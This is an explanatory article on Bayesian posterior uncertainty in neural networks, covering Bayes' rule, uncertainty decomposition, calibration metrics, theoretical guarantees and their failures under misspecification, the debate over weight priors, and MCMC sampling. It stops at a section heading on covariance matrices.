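# Bayesian posterior uncertainty in machine-learning models: calibration, overfitting and sequential learning

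## What is a posterior over a model's parameters, and what is it for?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, these are mostly the weights on the connections between units, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Ordinary training searches for the one setting of the parameters that best fits the data, then uses only that setting to make predictions. But a finite dataset is rarely enough to identify a single setting. Bayesian learning therefore assigns a probability to every possible setting, updates these probabilities using the data, and predicts with all the settings, each weighted by its updated probability. The updated distribution is the posterior, and a neural network whose weights have a posterior instead of fixed values is a Bayesian neural network.

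Advocates claim three benefits, which *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) presents together in a slightly different form. First, the model's confidence should become more reliable, because settings that fit the data equally well may give different predictions for a new case, and averaging those predictions takes the differences into account. Second, the model should overfit less, that is, depend less on accidents of its training examples, because its predictions don't rest on a single fit. Third, it should learn new material without catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data), because the posterior from the old data can serve as the starting point for the new.

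The idea is older than deep learning. In 1992 David MacKay published a practical Bayesian framework for networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change, and in 1995 Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method from physics, to the same problem. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, recount that these early works generally favoured models as flexible as possible. Neal took this to its limit in 1996, showing that a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution directly over functions, as its number of hidden units grows without bound. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) dates the revival of these methods in deep learning from 2011, when Graves and, separately, Welling and Teh introduced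 versions that could handle larger networks and datasets. Blundell and colleagues added another in 2015. In the same year Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, reinterpreted dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, as approximate Bayesian inference. Many engineers already used dropout, so they could now get a rough posterior with little extra work.

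### Bayes' rule and the posterior average

Let $w$ stand for one complete setting of the parameters and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule is then

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, the distribution over settings before seeing the data. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that the setting $w$ assigns to the observed data. The numerator is the product of the two. The denominator sums this product over every possible setting $w'$ and is there only to make the probabilities total one. The left side, $p(w \mid D)$, is the posterior. Because the denominator is the same for all $w$, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

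A point estimate keeps one setting and discards the rest of the distribution. Maximum likelihood picks the $w$ with the largest $p(D \mid w)$; maximum a posteriori, or MAP, picks the $w$ with the largest posterior density. Ordinary training is closer to this than it may look. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, minus the log likelihood is the cross-entropy loss that engineers minimise anyway, and the log prior enters as a penalty on implausible weights. So a prior and a likelihood are not enough to make a method Bayesian. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, remarks of MAP that "it is not at all Bayesian", since it still bets everything on one hypothesis. On his account the distinctive step is the one that comes afterwards, at prediction time:

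$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

In this formula, $x$ is a new input and $y$ is a possible output. $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability of that output under one setting $w$ of the parameters, $p(w \mid D)$ is the weight given to that setting after seeing the data $D$, and the integral sums over all settings. This is called posterior averaging, or Bayesian model averaging. The calculation assumes that one setting is right and averages only because the data have not yet shown which, so with more data the average normally narrows towards a single setting.

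Ordinary training amounts to replacing the posterior in the integral with an infinitely narrow spike at the point estimate. This loses almost nothing when the true posterior is already narrow, or when all the settings with appreciable weight make the same prediction. Wilson and Izmailov argue that neural networks are usually in the opposite situation, where many settings remain plausible given the data and make different predictions. Averaging ought to matter most for such networks, but nobody can compute the integral exactly because $w$ may have tens of millions of dimensions. Practical methods therefore use an approximate posterior.

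### Three tosses of a coin

A coin has a single parameter, $\theta$, the probability of heads, so every step can be done by hand. Suppose it lands heads three times in three tosses. The likelihood is $\theta^3$, which is largest at $\theta = 1$, so the best fit gives tails a probability of 0. Grosse, in *Lecture 7* of a course on neural networks, shows the problem with such a fit using a coin that lands heads twice in two tosses. A single tail in later tosses makes the log likelihood of the new data minus infinity.

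Now take a uniform prior, $p(\theta) = 1$ for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The posterior is proportional to $\theta^3$, and since the integral of $\theta^3$ from 0 to 1 is 1/4, the posterior density is $4\theta^3$. The probability that the next toss lands heads is the average of $\theta$ under this density:

$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 4\theta^3 \, d\theta = \frac{4}{5}$$

Tails gets probability 1/5. This more sensible answer comes from averaging over the posterior. The MAP estimate uses the same prior but still gives tails probability zero, because $4\theta^3$ peaks at $\theta = 1$.

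The prior affects how far the answer moves. Grosse derives a general formula for a convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, which have two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads is $(h + a)/(n + a + b)$, as if one had seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails before starting. The uniform prior has $a = b = 1$. A prior that leans mildly towards fair coins, $a = b = 2$, gives 5/7, or about 0.71, where the uniform prior gives 0.8. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the choice hardly matters. Maximum likelihood gives 0.550, the uniform prior 0.549 and the fair-leaning prior 0.548.

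The coin example also illustrates sequential updating. If a fourth toss lands tails, one can take $4\theta^3$ as the new prior and multiply it by the likelihood of the new toss, $1 - \theta$. The probability of heads becomes 2/3, the same value the formula gives for all four tosses together.

### Chance and ignorance

A predicted probability of 0.5 for heads can mean that the coin is known to be fair, or that it is heavily biased in an unknown direction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain if the parameters were known. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives sensor noise as an example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters, and more data can reduce it.

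The usual way to put numbers on the two is through entropy. For a distribution that gives outcome $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. Three quantities follow:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H[p(y \mid x, D)]$.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected entropy: compute $H[p(y \mid x, w)]$ for each setting separately, then average the results over the posterior.
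- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, total minus aleatoric.

The difference is never negative. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is how much one expects to learn about the parameters by seeing the outcome. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the split to a classical theorem of information theory.

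If two equally probable settings each assign heads a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each setting's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. If one setting instead assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and total are the same, but each setting's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. A point estimate could not distinguish these cases from its prediction alone, because it uses only one setting. The table adds the tossed coin, with the uniform prior.

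| Case | Probability of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two settings, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Two settings, 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| Coin after 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.121 |
| Coin after 55 heads in 100 tosses | 0.549 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.007 |

The formulas only estimate the quantities their labels name. If the coin in the third row is in fact fair, the uncertainty that no amount of tossing can remove is 1 bit, but the computed aleatoric part is 0.601 and even the total is too low. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that the expected entropy is only the model's current estimate of the irreducible uncertainty, that the difference is only its estimate of the reducible part, and that both can be far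 off when data are few. They found large errors even in simple models with exact inference, so approximation was not the cause. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the division depends on the chosen model. If a richer model were given the measured speed and spin of each toss, some of what now counts as chance could be learned.

When a finite set of predictions replaces the full posterior, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty also constrain each other. If two parameter settings are each completely certain about a coin, the total uncertainty is 0 bits when they agree and 1 bit when they disagree, and no value in between is possible. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) maps these impossible combinations for $N$ equally weighted predictions. They all have an aleatoric part of at most $1/N$ bits. The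 paper proves the exact shape of their boundary for two classes and conjectures it for more. In its experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the total fell to roughly 20 per cent in the largest. The aleatoric score was often better than the epistemic score at detecting images from classes held out of training, even though the epistemic score is the one meant to detect them.

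An alternative is to split variance instead of entropy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does this on the grounds that mutual information need not be largest under complete ignorance and need not grow as predictions spread apart around the same mean. For the settings 0.99 and 0.01, the variance split gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.2401 is epistemic and 0.0099 aleatoric, so the two methods give similar results here.

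### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Unlike these quantities, calibration involves a check against what actually happens. It is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70 per cent of the cases to which a calibrated model assigns 70 per cent come true. Whether a posterior produces calibrated predictions depends on whether the prior and the model are right. For a trained network, one has to measure calibration.

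The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $n$ is the total number. Suppose a two-class classifier makes ten predictions with confidence 0.9, of which eight are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which seven are right. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. If all twenty predictions are put in a single group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0, because the overconfidence in the first ten predictions cancels the underconfidence in the other ten. This is an extreme example of the sensitivity to grouping that Gillis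 and Trappenberg criticize in the ECE.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be computed without grouping the predictions. It is the average negative log of the probability given to the true answer, usually with natural logarithms, and lower is better. In the example, each correct prediction at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and each wrong one has a loss of 2.303 because the true answer got only 0.1. The average over the twenty predictions is 0.589, and the two confident mistakes account for almost two-fifths of the total loss. If the classifier had assigned 0.8 and 0.7 to the two groups, matching its accuracy on each, the NLL would have been 0.556 with the same answers right and wrong.

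NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she actually believes. Unlike ECE, it also rewards sharpness, meaning probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her colleague announces 90 per cent on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. He announces 10 per cent on the other 150, and it rains on 15. His ECE is also 0, but his NLL is lower, at 0.325 compared with her 0.611.

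## What does Bayesian reasoning guarantee, and under which assumptions?

Posterior averaging has two mathematical guarantees. Both assume that the parameters $w$ are drawn at random from the prior, and that the model with those parameters then generates the training data $D$ and the next outcome $y$. Under these assumptions, the averaged prediction is calibrated, and no other prediction from the same data has a lower expected log loss (the NLL of a single prediction).

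### Two short proofs

Calibration follows almost directly from the definition of conditional probability. Let $q = p(y=1 \mid x, D)$ be the probability that posterior averaging gives to the outcome 1 for a new input $x$. Then, for any value $c$,

$$P(y=1 \mid q=c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(y=1 \mid x, D) \;\big|\; q=c\,\bigr] = c$$

The middle expression averages over every combination of dataset and input that leads to the forecast $c$. For each combination, the conditional probability of the outcome is $c$, so the average is also $c$. This argument holds for small datasets as well as large ones.

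The result about log loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r)$ is the extra log loss a forecaster suffers on average by announcing $r$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, give a compact version of a proof that the statistician John Aitchison published in 1975. Write $p_w$ for the prediction under one setting $w$, $m$ for the posterior average and $r$ for any rival forecast. Then

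$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, r) = \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, r)$$

This follows from splitting $\log(p_w/r)$ into $\log(p_w/m) + \log(m/r)$ and averaging over outcomes and settings. The average of the second term depends on $w$ only through $p_w$, and the average of $p_w$ is $m$. The first term doesn't involve $r$, so a forecaster does best by announcing $m$, which makes the second term zero.

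That first term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is also the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty here is therefore the expected loss from not knowing the parameters. For the coin that landed heads three times in three tosses, even the best forecast, 4/5, loses an average of 0.121 bits relative to a forecaster who knows the coin's bias. A forecaster who announces 0.9 loses a further 0.064 bits on average.

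### An average over the prior

Both guarantees can fail for a particular true parameter value. Suppose every coin in a box is fair, and a forecaster with a uniform prior sees three tosses of each coin before predicting the fourth. About one coin in eight will show three heads. She will give each of those an 80 per cent chance of heads on the fourth toss, but only about half will land heads. Her average NLL over the whole box is 0.764, whereas a colleague who ignores the tosses and always predicts 50 per cent gets 0.693. If the coins' biases are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, as her prior assumes, her forecasts are calibrated and her average NLL falls to 0.587, while his stays at 0.693.

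For some simple models, averaging predicts better than plugging in a point estimate, whatever the true parameter value. Kuboki, citing Aitchison's paper and a 1977 paper by Murray, notes that plugging in a point estimate can seriously understate the spread of future data and often does worse than averaging with a vague prior at every parameter value. For example, when the data are normal with known variance and unknown mean, a forecast centred on the sample mean of $n$ measurements, with the known variance, has an expected excess loss of $1/(2n)$. Averaging under a flat prior keeps the centre but widens the variance by the factor $1 + 1/n$, which cuts the excess loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/n)$. With one measurement, the expected excess losses are 0.5 and 0.347, whatever the true mean. This calculation depends on the errors having the same distribution at every mean. Neural networks lack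 that symmetry, so for them the guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

### Why a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated

A forecaster cannot tell from her own probabilities alone whether her prior deserves this trust. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes this difficulty precise with a theorem about a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets she considers fair can guarantee her a loss. Each day she announces a probability of rain for the next day, having seen all earlier outcomes. Someone then picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as all days with a forecast near 30 per cent. If the test set grows without limit, she must assign probability one to the event that the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days in the test set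 shrinks to zero.

The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probability distribution, each day's error (outcome minus forecast) has expectation zero given the past. Dawid weights the $n$th error in the test set by $1/n$. The running sum of these weighted errors has variance at most $\pi^2/24$, because each error has variance at most 1/4 and the squared weights add up to at most $\pi^2/6$. The sum therefore converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero.

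This theorem concerns only what the forecaster expects, not the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane notes that someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and stay dry on all even-numbered ones is coherent, and must expect perfect calibration. Even if 80 per cent of past temperatures exceeded the forecaster's stated medians, coherence requires her to give a probability of one half to the next temperature exceeding its stated median. She had already taken her record into account when she chose that median, so adjusting it again for the same record would be incoherent. Dawid found this hard to accept and wondered whether some prior could correct itself under every such test. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

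Whether Bayesian forecasts are calibrated against real outcomes depends on the process that generates the data. Dawid shows that forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated in the long run if the model contains the true process, enough data would identify its parameters, and the prior doesn't rule out any of their possible values. He also warns that passing a simple calibration test is weak evidence that these conditions hold. For example, suppose each day in a town repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8, but a forecaster models rain as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Her forecasts settle near 50 per cent and it rains on half of all days, so her expected calibration error (ECE) goes to zero. Yet she still forecasts about 50 per cent on days that follow rain, when it rains 80 per cent of the time.

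The theorem also requires feedback after each forecast, which a trained classifier usually doesn't get on a test set. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines this case for events that the forecaster regards as interchangeable. Without feedback, she expects to be calibrated only if she also considers the events independent, and they aren't independent for her if they share an unknown parameter. For example, after three heads in three tosses, a forecaster without feedback must announce 0.8 for each of the next thousand tosses. She expects the proportion of heads to be close to the coin's unknown bias, which has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.16 under her posterior, so the proportion could be far from 0.8. A large calibration error on one test set is therefore compatible with a correct prior and exact inference if the posterior was still wide.

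### When no parameter setting is right

Clarke and Yao sort prediction problems by how far they depart from the assumptions of the proofs. The guarantees cover only the simplest case, where the list of candidate predictors contains one that is correct in the long run. More often, a best predictor exists but nobody can write it down, and Clarke and Yao think most people who gather data see their own problem this way. Some data may come from no stable process. Their example is the complete works of Shakespeare read as a string of letters, from which no analysis could produce a 155th sonnet.

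Under misspecification the posterior usually concentrates on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, just as it would concentrate on the true parameters if the model included them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.8, and gives each a prior probability of one half. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior favours 0.3 by about 4 to 1. Averaging over the posterior gives a forecast of 0.40, which is closer to the truth than either candidate. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior favours 0.3 by about 800,000 to 1. The forecast has worsened to 0.30, and the computed epistemic uncertainty is only about a millionth of a bit. A learner that used this posterior as the prior for its next task would start out almost certain of the wrong probability.

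Wilson and Izmailov recommend a richer model, one that gives some prior probability to every explanation its user considers possible. They argue that if a model excludes the truth, its posterior will contract around a wrong explanation. But the model's assumptions about noise can cause problems even when the true function is among the candidates.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested such a case in linear regression, which models an output as a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. Four variables each had a true weight of 0.1, and Bayesian averaging ran over nested models with up to 50 or up to 100 variables. When the noise variance was the same for every data point, as the model specifies, standard Bayes did very well, and adding 50 irrelevant variables made practically no difference. In the other experiment,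 a fair coin decided whether each data point was ordinary, with doubled noise variance, or "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero. The easy points lie on the correct regression line, and the best four-variable model still describes the average relationship perfectly. Yet the posterior moved towards models with far too many variables, and its squared error was much worse. Its predictions were also overconfident, with a larger squared error than the posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50.

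In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) attribute the failure to "hypercompression", in which the posterior favours distributions that are individually far from the truth but whose average is close to it. The easy points make this possible because complicated regression lines can agree there, where all inputs are zero, and disagree elsewhere. Their average is a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else. This forecast imitates the uneven noise that no single model in the set can represent, so it has a good log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen say that someone who cares only about log loss can keep using standard Bayes. The failure harms someone who wants the regression line or a reliable estimate of its squared error.

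Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. Their SafeBayes algorithm picks $\eta$ by checking how well successive posteriors predict the next data point. In a related experiment with polynomials, it chose about 0.4. SafeBayes performed far better than standard Bayes on the misspecified data and only slightly worse on the well-specified data. Common non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had serious problems in these experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they picked the example to be nasty and that its relevance to real data needs study. They also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes fails under some kinds of misspecification. Another repair changes the posterior's width directly. Zeng (2025) shows that, when the model is misspecified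 and the sample is large, predictions have lower expected KL loss with a "sandwich" posterior, whose spread reflects how much the estimate actually varies between datasets.

Averaging over several model structures can soften the effect of choosing a wrong one, as Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. It does so while the posterior remains spread over the alternatives, as with the two-bias coin at 10 tosses, but not once the posterior has settled on a single wrong structure.

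### The dispute over priors on weights

The other assumption is the prior. Engineers commonly give each weight of a network an independent normal distribution centred on zero, which expresses no knowledge of the task. In late 2019 Carles Gelada claimed on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Andrew Gordon Wilson posted a response, which he later developed into *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*. Gelada and Buckman then set out the criticism in full in *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*.

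Their argument begins with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit wrong labels perfectly. Some setting of the weights must therefore fit all the training data but give wrong answers on new inputs, while another fits the same data and gives right answers. Both have the same likelihood, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. If the prior gives similar probability to functions that generalise and functions that don't, so will the posterior, however large the dataset.

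For example, if ten inputs can each have label 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible functions, and a prior can treat them all as equally likely. After nine labels, two functions remain, and they disagree about the tenth input. The forecast for that input is 50 per cent, exactly as it was before any data. The guarantees still hold, because if functions really came from this prior, 50 per cent would be calibrated and no forecast could beat it on average. But they are not useful here, since the nine labels do not help predict the tenth.

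Gelada and Buckman suspect that real networks have such priors. Normal priors give similar density to nearby weights, and training moves the weights only slightly from their initial values, whether the labels are correct or corrupted. Good and bad solutions should therefore have similar prior density. They suggest that Bayesian networks may work in practice because the approximations stay far from the true posterior. They call all of this "pure speculation".

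Wilson agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, since it would amount to white noise, but he argues that a vague prior on weights is different. A convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, so random weights produce a highly structured distribution over functions. The network's ability to fit random labels shows only that this distribution includes functions that fit them, and those functions may still be improbable. He adds that the posterior average depends on volume as well as density. If good and bad solutions have equal density, but the good ones lie in broad, flat regions of weight space and the bad ones in narrow regions, the good ones will dominate the average.

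Wilson and Izmailov collected evidence for this position:

- They drew random weights for a small convolutional network and fed it handwritten digits. Its outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits, before any training.
- In an experiment they cite from Zhang and colleagues, passing photographs through an untrained convolutional network raised the test accuracy of a simple classifier from 54 to 71 per cent.
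- A Gaussian process fitted randomly labelled photographs with 100 per cent training accuracy and had 10.4 per cent test accuracy, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same model reached 54.3 per cent on the test set. Fitting noise is thus no peculiarity of neural networks, and it can coexist with a preference for structure.
- As they replaced more labels with random ones, the estimated marginal likelihood fell, for the Gaussian process and for a Bayesian neural network. The marginal likelihood is the denominator of Bayes' rule, the probability that the prior and model together assign to the data.

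The last result is the most relevant to the dispute. If $A$ and $B$ are two ways of labelling the test inputs, the posterior odds between them are $p(D, A)/p(D, B)$, a ratio of marginal likelihoods. A prior that gives correctly labelled data a higher marginal likelihood than corrupted data will therefore favour correct labels on new inputs. However, the network's figures came from a rough approximation. The experiment also corrupted labels throughout the dataset, so it doesn't measure those odds for any particular test input.

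Gelada and Buckman show that Bayesian inference can reduce uncertainty about new inputs only if the prior favours functions that generalise. The same is true of every kind of learning. As Arbel and colleagues explain, infinitely many rules fit any finite dataset, so a learner needs some further preference to choose among them. Wilson and Izmailov make a good case that standard architectures supply such a preference, but their evidence concerns which functions the prior favours, and calibration also depends on how strongly it favours them. Forecasts are overconfident if the prior favours the right kind of function too strongly and underconfident if it does so too weakly. It is therefore still reasonable for Gelada and Buckman to demand evidence that a given prior is good, which a measurement on unseen data can provide.

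### Is a posterior a measure of uncertainty at all?

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, object to the interpretation of the posterior itself. They start from a known equivalence. Of all distributions $\rho$ over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \rho}\bigl[-\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

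The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Neither measures how often an interval contains the true answer. Melev and Kauermann therefore regard the posterior as only a weighted collection of models, in which a 90 per cent interval covers the predictions of 90 per cent of the collection by weight. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, Bayesian intervals do have the right coverage when a correct model with a fixed number of parameters receives enough data. Modern networks often have more parameters than data points, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Melev and Kauermann also cite the finding that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with an artificially sharpened posterior, which one can read as a sign of misspecification.

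One proposal is to judge a prior by the coverage it produces on new data, and to correct the intervals with held-out examples. The method adjusts the quantiles of the averaged prediction, widening or narrowing the intervals until they contain the desired share of held-out outcomes. The test was a simulated linear regression with 20 coefficients, 30 training points, 30 held-out points and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the priors had variance 2 and means from −10 to 10. Coverage of the uncorrected intervals never reached 90 per cent and fell to about 50 per cent for the most extreme priors. The corrected intervals reached the target for prior means between −5 and 5. When the model lacked a variable with a strong effect, neither the corrected nor the uncorrected intervals reached the target.

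The simulation shows how much a bad prior can reduce coverage, but it doesn't show that Bayesian intervals are meaningless. With a prior mean of 10 and variance of 2, a typical coefficient lies about seven standard deviations from the prior mean, so the assumption behind the guarantee fails badly. With a mean of 0, the prior is only a little too wide, and exact intervals should cover slightly more than 90 per cent on average over coefficients drawn as in the simulation. The shortfall with that prior more likely comes from numerical approximation or from chance, since the results average only ten runs.

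The optimisation argument also has a gap, because an objective need not mention coverage for its solution to have it. The distribution that minimises the expression above is the same one that Bayes' rule yields, so the calibration proof applies to it however it is derived. Melev and Kauermann do show that the coverage is conditional on the prior and the model, and nobody can be sure that either is right in a large network. The best answer is therefore to treat the posterior as a proposal to be tested. Dawid reached the same position for statistical systems such as programs for medical diagnosis. People use these programs tentatively and modify them when their forecasts go wrong, so recalibrating them is not a problem, although it would make a personal forecaster incoherent.

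Held-out data cannot entirely replace the posterior. Melev and Kauermann's correction adjusts one number for all inputs, so the averaged prediction still determines which inputs get wider intervals. The correction also assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. Conformal prediction, a popular non-Bayesian way of building intervals from held-out data, needs this assumption in its standard form. Papamarkou and colleagues consider it an advantage of Bayesian methods that they can do without it. A Bayesian model can explicitly represent dependence between cases across time and space, but its intervals are then only as good as its description of that dependence.

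## How is the posterior of a neural network approximated?

Testing a posterior on held-out data requires computing it first, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. The denominator of Bayes' rule sums over every combination of weights. With only 20 weights and ten trial values for each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, which would take a computer about 3,000 years at a billion per second. Linear models with normal noise don't need this sum because their posterior has a formula, but networks are nonlinear in their weights and have no such formula.

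### The shape of the posterior

Many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number also leaves the output unchanged, so each setting in these networks lies on a continuous surface of equivalent ones.

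The posterior can also have separate peaks, called modes, that correspond to different functions. An approximation that misses one of these modes distorts the average prediction, but it can miss a rearranged copy of a mode without harm because the copy makes the same predictions.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that redundant units make this landscape smoother. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input, $M$ hidden units and one output:

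$$f(x) = x \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}$$

The data can determine only the slope, $\beta$, which is the sum over hidden units of the product of each unit's two weights. With one hidden unit, the weights must lie near the two branches of the curve $w_1 w_2 = \beta$. A normal prior is highest at the point on each branch where the weights have equal magnitude, because the sum of their squares is smallest there. With many units, fixing the sum of the products barely constrains each pair of weights. If there are $M$ units, the covariance between the two weights of a unit is $\beta/M$, and each weight's variance approaches its prior variance as $M$ grows. For a slope of 1, a prior variance of 1 and 100 units, the correlation within a pair is about 0.01.

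Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance to the prior "prior conformity". They prove related results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where several units can replace one without changing the function. For deeper networks they rely on a local approximation and on experiments with up to 10 million samples. In these experiments, weights in the middle layers looked much like draws from the prior, while the distributions of weights in the first and last layers often differed from it. The networks had still learned from the data, which constrain the weights jointly. In the linear example, each of 200 weights can vary almost freely while the sum of their products stays fixed, and the weights of the larger networks were also correlated in intricate ways.

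Redundancy can also help algorithms that explore the posterior. They can get stuck where every ReLU outputs zero, because the gradient vanishes there. With $M$ units, a single positive input and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, every ReLU outputs zero with probability $2^{-M}$, which is one in four for two units and less than one in a million for 20. In two of the experiments, one with a fully connected network and one with a convolutional network, the predictive score levelled off after about 10 to 20 independent runs. This is encouraging, but all the runs could still have missed important regions of the posterior.

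### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods take random steps through weight space so that the fraction of time spent in each region eventually matches its posterior probability. They need only the ratio of the posterior at two points, so the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule cancels.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose low points are the probable settings. It gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the simulation's numerical error. After discarding an initial stretch, it uses the accepted positions as samples.

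Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier. The data were 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so three chains of 290 samples required about 61 million gradients over the full dataset, each taking about as much computation as an ordinary training pass. The team spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a trial, making them 50 times longer cut the average acceptance rate from 72 to 12.5 per cent.

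To check whether the chains had converged, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variance of all the chains pooled with the variance within each one. The ratio should be close to 1 if every chain samples from the same distribution. It was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on a set of film reviews, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains had therefore settled in different parts of weight space but made similar predictions, as one would expect if many settings of the weights compute similar functions.

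Minibatch variants estimate the gradient from a small random part of the data. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \epsilon\, g(w_t) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi_t$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, $g$ the estimated gradient of the log posterior and $\xi_t$ fresh normal noise. Izmailov and colleagues ran it for 10,000 passes over the data, about one six-thousandth of the HMC computation. The saving brings bias, because SGLD omits the accept-or-reject step and the minibatches add noise of their own. Duffield and colleagues note that the bias disappears in the long run if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Other variants add momentum, or repeatedly raise and lower the step size. With any of these samplers, one has to store many copies of the network and run all of them for each prediction.

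### Why a full covariance matrix is impossible

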